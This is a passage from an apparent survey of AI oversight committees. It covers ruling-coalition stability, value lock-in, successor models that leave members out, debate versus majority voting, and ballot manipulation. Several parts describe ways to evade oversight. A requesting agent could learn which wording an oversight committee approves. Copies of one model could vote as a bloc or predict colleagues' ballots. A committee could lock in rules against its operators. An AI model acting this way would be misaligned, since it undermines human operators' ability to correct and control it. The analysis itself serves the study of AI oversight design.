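Members who care about accuracy have a reason to keep their colleagues, because a larger group makes fewer mistakes if its members err independently. Gafni adds this motive in a variant of the model. Members stand in a fixed order, and a ruling group of size *k* consists of the first *k* of them and decides by majority. The utility of a member inside the group is

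λ/k + (1 − λ)P(k)

where *P*(*k*) is the probability that a majority of the group is right and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that members give to their share of power or resources. A member outside the group gets only the second term.

If members care only about their share, ruling groups shrink until one or two members are left. If they care only about accuracy, the whole committee rules, or all but one member if its size is even. If they care about both, the first five members of a committee of seven have to weigh a bigger share each against a less accurate majority. The table gives the largest λ at which they keep the other two.

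| Each member's chance of being right | Accuracy of five | Accuracy of seven | Largest λ at which all seven stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 71.0% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 0.09 |

Better members make the full committee less stable, because the last two seats then add very little accuracy. Gafni makes the same point about human voters, whose stable ruling group may become much smaller if AI improves their judgement. Correlated errors, which are common among language models, would also lower these limits because additional members would contribute less.

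Larger groups can remain stable when their members care more about power, because each member gains less from expelling others. Expelling two of seven members raises everyone else's share of power by 40%, while expelling two of 200 raises it by 1%. When members are right 60% of the time and λ, the weight they put on power, is 0.6, Gafni finds three stable outcomes: a dictator, a small ruling group, and a committee of 217. The group's starting size determines which one it reaches. When λ rises to 0.9, the large committee is no longer stable.

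### Members who look ahead

Foresight does not prevent a takeover in a five-member committee that decides by majority. The three members who would gain from taking control know that they can keep it as long as indifferent members vote for the status quo, so they have no reason to fear the first step.

Being able to vote on its own rules and members can stop a committee that needs four votes out of five from switching to a simple majority. All five members would prefer a simple majority, with a utility of 0.688 instead of 0.625, but it would let three members take control and leave the other two with 0.5. The switch needs four votes, and only three members can end up in the ruling group, so members who foresee the takeover will not approve the switch.

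Gafni checked by computer all 1,683 weighted voting rules for five members, assuming even odds. Eighty are stable when members are myopic and keep the status quo if indifferent, and another 86 become stable when members look ahead. One of those 86 gives one member two votes and the others one each, and requires four of the six votes. It gives the five members a total utility of 3.31, compared with 3.25 under a majority vote among only three of them. A plain majority of all five would give the highest total, 3.44, but it isn't stable even when members look ahead.

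### Why members may refuse to expel anyone

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies ruling groups whose members cannot make binding promises. A group lasts only if it is powerful enough to defeat any rival and no part of it could break away and become a new ruling group that would itself last. A breakaway group that could not last does not count, because some of its members would soon be expelled in turn.

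Suppose members have almost equal power, each wants to belong to the smallest possible ruling group, and expelled members never return. An expulsion needs the support of members who together hold more than half of the group's power. One can work out which group sizes last by starting with the smallest and moving up.

| Size of the group | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | It lasts. |
| 2 | The slightly stronger member expels the other. |
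| 3 | It lasts. A pair would shrink to one member, so the weaker member of any pair refuses to expel the third. |
| 4 to 6 | Three members with more than half of the power expel the rest. |
| 7 | It lasts. Any smaller majority would shrink to three, so at most three members could gain, and they cannot outvote the other four. |
| 8 to 14 | Seven members with more than half of the power expel the rest. |

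The next size that lasts is 15, and each later one is also one more than twice the previous size. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of the research, concludes that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

Software can give every member exactly one vote, which changes the committee sizes that last. If a tie leaves the membership unchanged, neither member of a pair can expel the other, so a pair lasts. Two members of a committee of three can then safely expel the third. The lasting sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

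Whether a seven-member committee keeps all its members therefore depends on how it breaks ties in votes on membership. If ties go to the side with the most senior member, the committee stays at seven. Leaving the membership unchanged after a tie looks more cautious in a single vote, but it allows four members to expel the other three and then stay together.

A lasting size gives little protection against accidents. If one of seven members breaks down and nobody replaces it, three of the remaining six can expel the other three when seniority breaks ties. Binding promises would also make expulsions possible. If four of the seven could commit to never expelling each other, they could expel the other three under either tie-breaking rule.

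### Why useful reforms fail

Fear of later changes can also preserve a bad arrangement. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) analyses a general model in which today's decisions determine tomorrow's rules and distribution of power. An arrangement can last because the alternatives with enough support to replace it would not last themselves. Members often resist changes that would increase efficiency because they expect those changes to lead to further ones.

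For example, a committee of three might consider admitting a security specialist that would catch errors the others miss. If members have almost equal power, a committee of four would not last, because three members could expel the other, possibly one of the original three. If two of the original members fear losing their seats, they will reject the specialist, even though all three would prefer a committee of four that stayed together.

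The same reasoning could protect a committee from a harmful change or block a beneficial one, because it depends on whether members fear the consequences of a change, regardless of whether the change is good for the people the committee serves. It also depends on members predicting several votes ahead. Members who considered only the current vote would admit the specialist and might then expel one of the original members.

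### Building a successor that leaves members out

A committee that can approve its own replacement can remove members without voting to expel them. Suppose an AI system's values consist of several value systems that decide by voting, and the system is about to build a more powerful successor. If the proposed successor represented only some of the current value systems, those included would vote for it and those left out would vote against it. Participants in two MIRIx workshops on AI alignment in Boston called this problem *ensemble stability*.

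Three members of the five-member committee can take control without changing the voting rule, by approving a software update that installs a new committee with three members. A majority has the same reason to vote for this update as before. An oversight committee with the power to approve training runs or deployments could face such a request in its ordinary work.

The workshop participants looked for a voting system that would reliably avoid this and did not find one. The alternative was a special rule for building successors, but that needs a definition of "successor" without loopholes. A new model that replaces the committee clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the definition should cover a fine-tuned copy of one member, or a helper program that takes over most of the committee's cases. Gafni has a similar doubt about separate rules for constitutional changes. An ordinary vote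 can often decide budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and a majority with these powers may be able to make the stricter rule meaningless.

One reply compares the successor to a voting bloc that its members can never leave, and suggests randomised voting as a partial remedy. Members act as if the committee will draw one ballot at random and follow it, so even a small minority expects some influence. They might all agree, before they know which proposals will come up, never to vote for a successor that leaves anyone out.

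Not every member would sign such an agreement. Suppose seven members each expect to decide one case in seven, and a successor would represent only four of them, each deciding one case in four. A member with the same chance of inclusion as the others has a 4/7 chance of deciding a quarter of the cases, so its expected share is 1/7, the same as now. It gains from the agreement only if it dislikes the risk, or if seven members can achieve more through compromise than four can. A member with a 90% chance of inclusion, perhaps because it expects to make the first proposal, has an expected share of 0.225 and would rather not sign.

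The outcome also depends on whether the committee actually draws a ballot at random. If members only act as if it did, and the option with the most votes wins, four of the seven can still pass their successor. With a real draw, even one member can cause lock-in. If that member keeps proposing a successor that represents only itself, and the other six always vote against it, the proposal has a one in seven chance each time and a 79% chance of passing at least once in ten votes. Because an irreversible proposal needs to win only once, a lottery shares out decisions fairly over time only if they can be reversed.

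### How long could lock-in last?

Human institutions change partly because people die, forget, and come to want different things. AI institutions might lack these sources of change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years or longer. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

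The argument has three steps. First, digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed record of the values, or even a whole AI system that applies them to new situations. Second, AI systems could do all the work the institution needs to survive, so it would not depend on people whose wishes might change. Third, an institution with uncontested economic and military power could store copies of itself in many places and prevent anyone from building a rival.

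Learning could still change the values of an individual AI system. *AGI and Lock-in* describes several ways to prevent this. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each difficult case. It could frequently reset working systems to an earlier state. It could also give many copies slightly different backgrounds, ask each for an independent judgement, and follow the majority.

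This last method uses a committee to prevent change. If each of seven copies independently had a 10% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, a majority would be wrong in only about 0.3% of cases. But the vote removes only drift that is effectively random. If the same experience pushes all the copies toward the same error, the majority shifts too, and the committee then preserves that error as well as it would have preserved the original values. Li and Hai's finding that repeated runs of one model almost always vote alike suggests that the copies would need very different backgrounds to be useful.

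The claim about millions of years concerns what is feasible, not what is likely. It assumes that people can reliably give AI systems the intended values, which according to the paper nobody yet knows how to do, and that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution. A committee that oversees a coding agent has no such support, and its operators can switch it off. But AI systems can already be copied exactly and reset, so a small committee could keep a bad rule unchanged for as long as its operators left it running.

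Lock-in can also preserve something good. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive in the long run. It also notes that an institution can resist every influence except the decisions of particular people. For an oversight committee, these could be human operators who can replace its members or restore an earlier rule. They would keep that power only if they could use it without the committee's approval.

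## Do committees of language models settle, and do more rounds help?

Committees of language models often fail to settle, even when agreement is the only goal. In a standard debate between copies of one model, a member's average chance of being right hardly changes from round to round, and a plain majority vote on the first answers usually does about as well as the debate or better. Debate can improve on this if right answers have more influence than wrong ones.

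The theorems about repeated voting assume that members follow a rule, such as always making a best response. Language models generate replies to prompts and may not follow such a rule, so only experiments can show what a group of them will do.

### Can members agree on a number?

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested one of the simplest forms of agreement. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group must settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent gains more from one number than from another. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid if all the agents then hold the same number and it is one of those they started with.

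If every agent announced a number and then switched to the lowest number announced, the group would agree in two rounds. The agents had no such rule; their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a value that would help the group agree. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile members ended in valid agreement. Most of the others stalled until time ran out, and few ended with a wrong or mixed result.

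| Condition | Runs ending in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible hostile agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |

Qwen3 is a family of open models, and 8B and 14B stand for 8 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger model did far better. The last two rows show that telling members to watch for saboteurs made agreement rarer in groups that had none, and roughly doubled the time that successful groups needed.

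These stalls matter most for committees that wait for unanimity, as ReConcile does. A committee that decides by plurality always has a decision, however much its members disagree. Three options should also be easier to agree on than 51 numbers. Unlike these agents, though, members of a real committee may have reasons to hold out for a particular decision.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and added a filter from the theory of unreliable computer networks. The filter removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest numbers sent to an agent before the agent sees them. Engineers designed such filters to remove extreme values from faulty or hostile members, but this one also helped when every member was honest. With *f* set to 6, all ten runs without hostile members ended in agreement,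 compared with six out of ten without the filter.

Ten runs are a small sample, and in other batches of ten the unfiltered groups agreed seven to nine times. Still, filtering could plausibly improve agreement. Removing six numbers from each end leaves an agent with only two or three from the middle, which are usually close together, so the agents have much less to disagree about.

The same filter would work on the seven-member committee's decisions, because they can be ordered from most to least cautious. In that order, the sincere ballots are two for Block, two for Escalate and three for Approve. Removing three from each end leaves one ballot for Escalate, which is the Condorcet winner. However, Anand and Pappas tested only agents with no preference between the numbers. Members who wanted Approve or Block would still need a reason to follow the filtered result.

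### Majorities that dissolve in the next round

A group's majority answer may also change. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. If voting stopped there, 17 would win. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one corrects its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13, giving a majority for the correct answer, 13.

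The example shows what can happen but not how often. To see how readily models change their answers, Ruan and colleagues paired a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, with a much stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and let each read the other's reasoning.

| Test | Model | Right before | Right after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1-8B | 88% | 96% | 17 of 100 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 98% | 1 of 100 |
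| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Llama 3.1-8B | 43% | 79% | 64 of 100 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 63% | 1 of 100 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Llama 3.1-8B | 3% | 54% | 70 of 90 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 72% | 10 of 90 |

A majority of weak members can therefore disappear as soon as they read a better argument, while a strong member hardly ever changes its vote. Harder questions also take more rounds. A group of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on the school problems, 2.3 on MMLU and 4.1 on AIME. A committee that always stops after three rounds would run longer than necessary on easy questions and stop too early on hard ones.

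Ruan and colleagues propose Aegean, a protocol that can be set to accept an answer only when enough agents have given it for several rounds in a row. This would prevent the early decision for 17, but it would not detect every unstable vote. When the seven-member committee votes in parallel, three members vote Approve in every round while the other four swap ballots. If the rule required three supporters, it would accept Approve, although any one of those four could overturn it.

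Models also change their votes when they make rules together. In *NomicLaw*, a simulation by Hota and Jokinen (2025), agents respond to each legal dilemma over five rounds. In each round, every agent proposes a law, argues for it and votes for one of the proposals. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points, and a tie earns 5. Agents changed their vote between consecutive rounds 72% of the time in groups of ten different models and 43% of the time in groups of five copies of one model. The average over all settings was 58%. In the mixed groups, 30 of the 120 rounds ended without a winner.

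These rates are at best a rough guide to how often a member would reverse its decision on a single case. The proposals were new in every round, so an agent that changed its vote was supporting a different colleague, but not necessarily a different opinion. The rates also depend on group size, because agents voting at random would switch 90% of the time in a group of ten and 80% in a group of five. Hota and Jokinen suggest that copies of one model stick with a consensus once they have found it. Many copies also kept voting for themselves, which may have limited switching. Llama 2 voted for itself in 87% of rounds when it played against its own copies.

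### Can harmless rewording change the decision?

A committee's decision may be stable within one run and still depend on trivial details of how the run began. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with committees of five agents that deliberated for 20 rounds. They wrote 12 scenarios on topics such as health, immigration and AI governance, each with three policy options. In each round, an agent read the scenario, all members' positions and some recent arguments, then wrote its own argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

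In their most controlled experiment, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B on a single graphics card and removed all randomness, so the same text always gave the same output. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. In nearly all the scenarios, runs that started from different versions moved further apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed.

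Shimao and colleagues measure the effect of wording on decisions by the share of versions that do not lead to the most common recommendation. If this share is 0.6, only 8 of the 20 versions lead to that recommendation. Decisions were especially sensitive to wording in four scenarios, on health, income, speech and climate. Wording also affected the judgements members made independently and only once, but often less, so discussion tends to magnify the effect.

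An oversight committee could approve a request to "delete the old backup folder" but block one to "remove the folder of old backups". The agent asking for permission usually writes the request, so it might learn which wording gets approved.

To measure how fast runs separate, Shimao and colleagues average the five members' preferences in each round. If one run's average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the three options and another's is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of runs in round *t*. With 20 runs there are 190 pairs.

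If D(t) grows by a constant percentage in each round, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The researchers fit such a line to rounds 3 to 20 and call its slope λ. A positive slope means that the runs are separating, and the distance doubles every

ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

rounds. They report exact slopes for a second experiment, with commercial models that they reached over the internet. Here they did not change the wording at all. They ran the same committee on the same health scenario about 20 times, at temperature 0, a setting that many users expect to make a model's output almost repeatable.

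| Committee | Slope λ | Rounds for the distance to double | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 | 1.5 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 | 2.4 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 | 5.0 times |

The single model was GPT-4.1-mini. The mixed committee combined it with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. The roles were a chair and one advocate each for welfare, rights, equity and security.

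Giving roles to copies of one model made the runs separate faster, and so did mixing models. Doing both had less effect than mixing models alone, so the effects of different kinds of diversity don't simply add up. The chair, whose job was to bring the arguments together, was often an important source of the separation. Removing the chair slowed the separation in all five scenarios tested, but the effect was clear in only two.

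Li and Hai found that errors are more independent across different models than across copies of one model, which is a good reason to mix models. But in this scenario, the mixed committee without roles was the least repeatable.

Li and Hai also found that asking one model the same question again almost never changes its vote. This is compatible with runs drifting apart at temperature 0. A small difference in a model's text seldom turns an approval into a rejection, so it disappears when software records only the vote. In a discussion, the other members read the text and respond to it, so the difference can grow.

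The effect of memory supports this explanation. When Shimao and colleagues let agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the runs separated more slowly in all four scenarios they tested. Cutting memory to a single argument also slowed separation in both scenarios where they tried it.

A shorter memory may not help every group, however. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 simulations of a game in which 16 agents try to adopt a common name for something. Two neighbours in a network meet, each picks one of ten letters, and both gain points if the letters match. The agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. With a longer memory, groups settled more slowly in networks with short paths between agents and faster in networks with tight clusters, but the faster settling usually meant that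 different clusters got stuck on different letters sooner.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the agents' choices were predicted well by a simple model in which each agent picks the letter its partners have used most in recent meetings. This rule is close to the myopic best response in the theory of iterative voting, which suggests that the theory may describe language models reasonably well in simple games.

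Growing distances between similar starting points are typical of chaotic systems, but Shimao and colleagues say they have not proved chaos in the mathematical sense. They treat the slope as a practical measure of instability and do not claim that all committees are unstable. The distance between two averages can never exceed √2, so exponential growth must eventually stop. In the experiment with commercial models, new random differences may also enter in every round, so the slopes there are weaker evidence that discussion amplifies small differences.

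A low slope is also not evidence that a committee decides well. A committee that blocked every request would have zero distance between its runs. The policy scenarios have no agreed right answers, so they cannot be used to test whether steadier committees decide better.

### What shared errors do to a majority

Questions with known answers let researchers check whether a committee is right. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the committee grows, provided that members are right more often than not and err independently.

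The independence condition fails when the same cases are hard for all the models. Suppose one in five of a committee's cases is tricky and the rest are ordinary. Each member is right 92.5% of the time on ordinary cases and 30% of the time on tricky ones, and within each type the members err independently.

| | Ordinary cases | Tricky cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 92.5% | 30% | 80% |
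| Majority of seven | 99.9% | 12.6% | 82.4% |
| Majority of a very large committee | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The majority of seven is right 82% of the time, slightly more often than a single member, but independent errors would give 97%. Adding many more members removes that small gain. The majority corrects stray errors on ordinary cases, but on tricky cases it reliably outvotes the few members that are right. The correlation between two members' errors in this example is 0.39, the same as the average Kohli measured among nine real models.

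*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the theorem to members that may abstain. Each member first works through practice cases, learns whether it got each one right, and estimates its own reliability. For example, a member that starts with no opinion about its reliability and gets three cases right and two wrong estimates a 65% chance that it is right more often than not. A member votes on the final case only if this chance is above a set threshold. Karge proves that the chance of a correct majority still approaches 100% under suitable conditions.

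This filter removes members that are unreliable in general, but the proof still assumes that members err independently. The filter would not help with the tricky cases above, because every member there is right 80% of the time overall. After enough practice, they would all vote confidently on the cases that most of them get wrong.

### Why debate need not improve accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that in a simple model of debate, members that are right do not, on average, persuade the others when they discuss a case before voting. In the model, each member gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the member adds one to an answer's weight for every peer that gave that answer.

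Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then receives the answers of five equally reliable peers. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its weights become 6 and 4, and its probability of answering correctly is still 0.6. The actual result depends on how many peers are right.

| Peers that are right | Chance of this | Agent's new belief in the right answer |
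|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is exactly 0.6. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Debate moves the agent's belief up or down, but does not tend to move it towards the truth.

The beliefs settle in this model because each round adds five votes to a growing total, so later rounds change the proportions less and less. A lucky first round may carry the beliefs above 0.6, but they may just as easily settle well below it. Seeing that the members have stopped changing their minds therefore gives an observer no information about whether they are right.

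More rounds can make the final vote slightly worse. If five such agents vote on their first answers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they all see the same five answers, update as in the table and then vote, the majority is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but they now tend to be right or wrong together, so taking a majority helps less.

The theorem requires an agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the peers it listens to. If the peers in the example were right 80% of the time, the agent would receive four correct answers on average, which would raise its belief to 0.7. If a stronger agent listened to weaker peers, its belief would fall on average. Choi and colleagues extend the result to groups whose members differ, where a suitable measure of the whole group's belief is again a martingale.

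### Debate compared with a plain vote

The same paper compares debate with majority voting on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, how a text is likely to continue, and which of two replies people prefer. Each group consisted of five copies of one model. In the version of debate described below, each copy sees the others' answers, and the group takes a majority vote after the last round.

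| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting without debate had the highest average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Individual agents' average accuracy barely changed over the rounds, as the theorem predicts.

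For Qwen, though, the plain vote leads only because of arithmetic. On those problems, voting was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. Averaged over the other six sets, two rounds of debate scored 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by more than two points when arithmetic is excluded. These results suggest that debate seldom beats a plain vote by much and sometimes does far worse, although it takes several times as many model calls.

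Choi and colleagues also gave copies of Qwen different roles. A group with roles such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer solved 94% of school mathematics problems by voting and 80% after two rounds of debate. On medical questions, a group that included a doctor and a psychologist did slightly better with debate (84%) than with voting (82%).

They then changed how agents respond to each other. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if the majority gave the same answer in the previous round. In another, it adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability. Both versions were more accurate than ordinary debate, averaging about 76% with Qwen, but less accurate on average than the plain vote. In a third version, agents could not abandon the right answer once they had found it, and accuracy rose above 82%. This version cannot be used on real cases because it requires knowing the right answer,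 but it shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents talk each other out of correct answers.

### When can debate help?

This picture conflicts with the assumption behind Ruan and colleagues' protocol, which is that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Their own data only partly support that assumption. After reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Llama solved 54% of the AIME problems, far more than before, but if it had always matched the better solution, it would have solved at least the 70% that DeepSeek-R1 had.

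In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) reconcile the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and others, in which debate can beat a majority vote. Hu's model requires at least one agent to start with a response that clearly fits the truth better than any alternative. The others can then recognise its value and build on it. If no response stands out, agents can only go by how many of them gave each answer, and debate neither helps nor hurts on average.

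Whether more rounds help therefore depends mainly on whether members can tell a good answer from a bad one when they see it. A correct proof is often easier to check than to find, which may be why Llama gained so much from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In an oversight committee, one member might find a log entry showing that a folder has no backup, and the others could all check the entry and rightly change their minds. If members only exchange verdicts and general worries about risk, the martingale result is the better guide.

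Yoa and colleagues conclude that a system should use debate selectively. In their design, one leading agent answers first. It then consults peers, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest low confidence. They report accuracy comparable to that of full debate, with close to the compute of a single agent.

Giving more weight to confident answers also breaks the symmetry. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round if more confident answers are more often right.

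In the earlier example, suppose that three of the five peers are right and that the agent multiplies each vote by the peer's confidence. If the right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.4, the weights of 3 and 2 grow to 5.4 and 2.8, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.66. If the scores are swapped, it falls to 0.54. Weighting votes by confidence therefore helps only if peers judge their confidence well and report it honestly. Language models are often sure of wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to report more accurate scores and to consider others' scores.

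They also made the starting answers more varied. Their system draws ten answers from the model and picks five, with as many different answers among them as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91%. The debate that follows is unchanged and is still a martingale.

| Test | Model | Plain debate | Majority vote | Variety and confidence |
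|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Formal logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 54.8% | 61.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| All of MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% | 29.0% | 35.2% |

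The combination beat a majority vote on all these tests, including GPQA, which was not part of the training. Most of the gains are a few percentage points, but on MMLU overall they are half a point or less. With both models, variety without confidence scores did worse than the majority vote on MMLU. The variety of starting answers was barely correlated with the benefit of debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). The main comparison doesn't include a plain vote among the specially trained models, so some of the gain may come from better individual answers rather than better debate.

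### Would larger models do better?

Most of these experiments used small models, and none used the strongest models available in autumn 2026.

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on a number (Berdoz and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B and 14B |
| Agreement with a filter (Anand and Pappas) | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Changing answers (Ruan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1; GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the number of rounds |
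| Rewording (Shimao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Identical reruns (Shimao and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini; a mix that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Debate or vote (Choi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Confidence and variety (Zhu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |

Model size probably matters most for whether a committee can agree at all. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement about four times as often as Qwen3-8B, so the overall rate of 41.6% is a poor guide to what a much stronger model would achieve. Berdoz and colleagues list testing only two sizes from a single family as a limitation. A frontier model might well think of a rule such as taking the lowest number, although all the members would have to choose the same rule.

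Whether debate beats voting may depend less on model size. Choi and colleagues repeated two of their tests with Qwen2.5-32B. On school mathematics, the vote scored 94.3% and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%, a much smaller gap than the roughly five points that debate lost with Qwen2.5-7B. On text continuation, the figures were 86.7% and 86.3%. Debate brought no gain on either test, though the mathematics scores were already so high that there was little left to gain.

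The evidence from stronger models is less encouraging for repeatability. Runs of the mixed committee that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 separated faster than runs of the GPT-4.1-mini committee when neither committee had roles. The committees differed in both the strength and the variety of their models, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible. Running a committee of identical copies of a frontier model many times on the same request would distinguish the two explanations.

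## How can a member or a coalition manipulate the committee?

A member can manipulate the committee by misreporting its preferences on the ballot, by misleading the other members, or by voting as part of a bloc. Misreporting often fails or backfires, because its effect depends on how the others vote. Misleading other members can do more damage, especially if members rely on each other for evidence. Copies of one model can form a bloc without exchanging messages.

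### When a dishonest ballot backfires

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, under some preferences, a member can benefit from misreporting, but the member still has to find a misreport that works. Suppose the seven-member committee votes by the Borda rule, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. The Approve supporters might try to lower the score of Escalate, the leading option, by ranking it last instead of second.

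| Ballots | Approve | Escalate | Block | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely | 6 | 9 | 6 | Escalate |
| One Approve supporter ranks Escalate last | 6 | 8 | 7 | Escalate |
| Two Approve supporters do so | 6 | 7 | 8 | Block |
| All three do so | 6 | 6 | 9 | Block |

Every point the Approve supporters take from Escalate goes to Block, so two of them are enough to make Block win, the option they like least. They could never have made Approve win, because their ballots already give it as many points as they can. The other two options share the remaining 15 points, so one of them always has at least 8, which is more than Approve has. The Block supporters run the same risk. If both rank Escalate last, it falls to 7 points and Approve, their least preferred option, wins with 8.

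The same trick works against different opponents. Suppose the other four members all rank Escalate first, Approve second and Block last. Sincere votes give Approve 10 points, Escalate 11 and Block 0. If two Approve supporters now rank Escalate last, Escalate drops to 9 and Approve wins, although four of the seven members prefer Escalate to everything else. Block gains only 2 points, so the two supporters don't risk electing it.

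### Which rules are hardest to exploit?

A manipulator usually has only partial information about the other ballots. To measure how much this hinders manipulation, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 simple neural networks (not language models) in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024), each to vote on behalf of one committee member. The committees had 5 to 21 voters and three to six options, and everyone else voted sincerely. Each network received that member's preferences and one piece of information about the group, such as the number of first-choice votes for each option or the winner of every head-to-head comparison.

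Even small networks could easily exploit Borda. The most resistant of the eight rules were minimax (called maximin in the earlier simulations) and Split Cycle, which discards the weakest majority in each majority cycle and elects whatever is then unbeaten. When the researchers placed voters and options at random on a plane, with voters preferring nearby options, even the best networks could not learn to gain by manipulating either rule.

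Instant runoff, the single-winner form of STV, also resisted manipulation fairly well, though a manipulator that knows every ballot can exploit it more than some other rules. It resisted less well when the networks knew only who would win a sincere vote. They then captured 30–40% of the gain available to a fully informed manipulator, whereas under minimax and Split Cycle they gained almost nothing or lost.

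If all seven committee members voted sincerely, minimax and Split Cycle would both choose Escalate, the Condorcet winner. If two Approve supporters instead ranked Escalate last, Block would beat both rivals by 4 to 3 on the ballots cast and would win, so the attempt at manipulation would backfire under these rules too.

An AI committee may be easier to manipulate than these results suggest. A member that shares a model with three colleagues can predict their ballots by working out its own, and one that can query copies of the others may learn nearly all the ballots in advance. The experiments also had only one manipulator at a time, and Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes strategically.

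### Do language models vote strategically?

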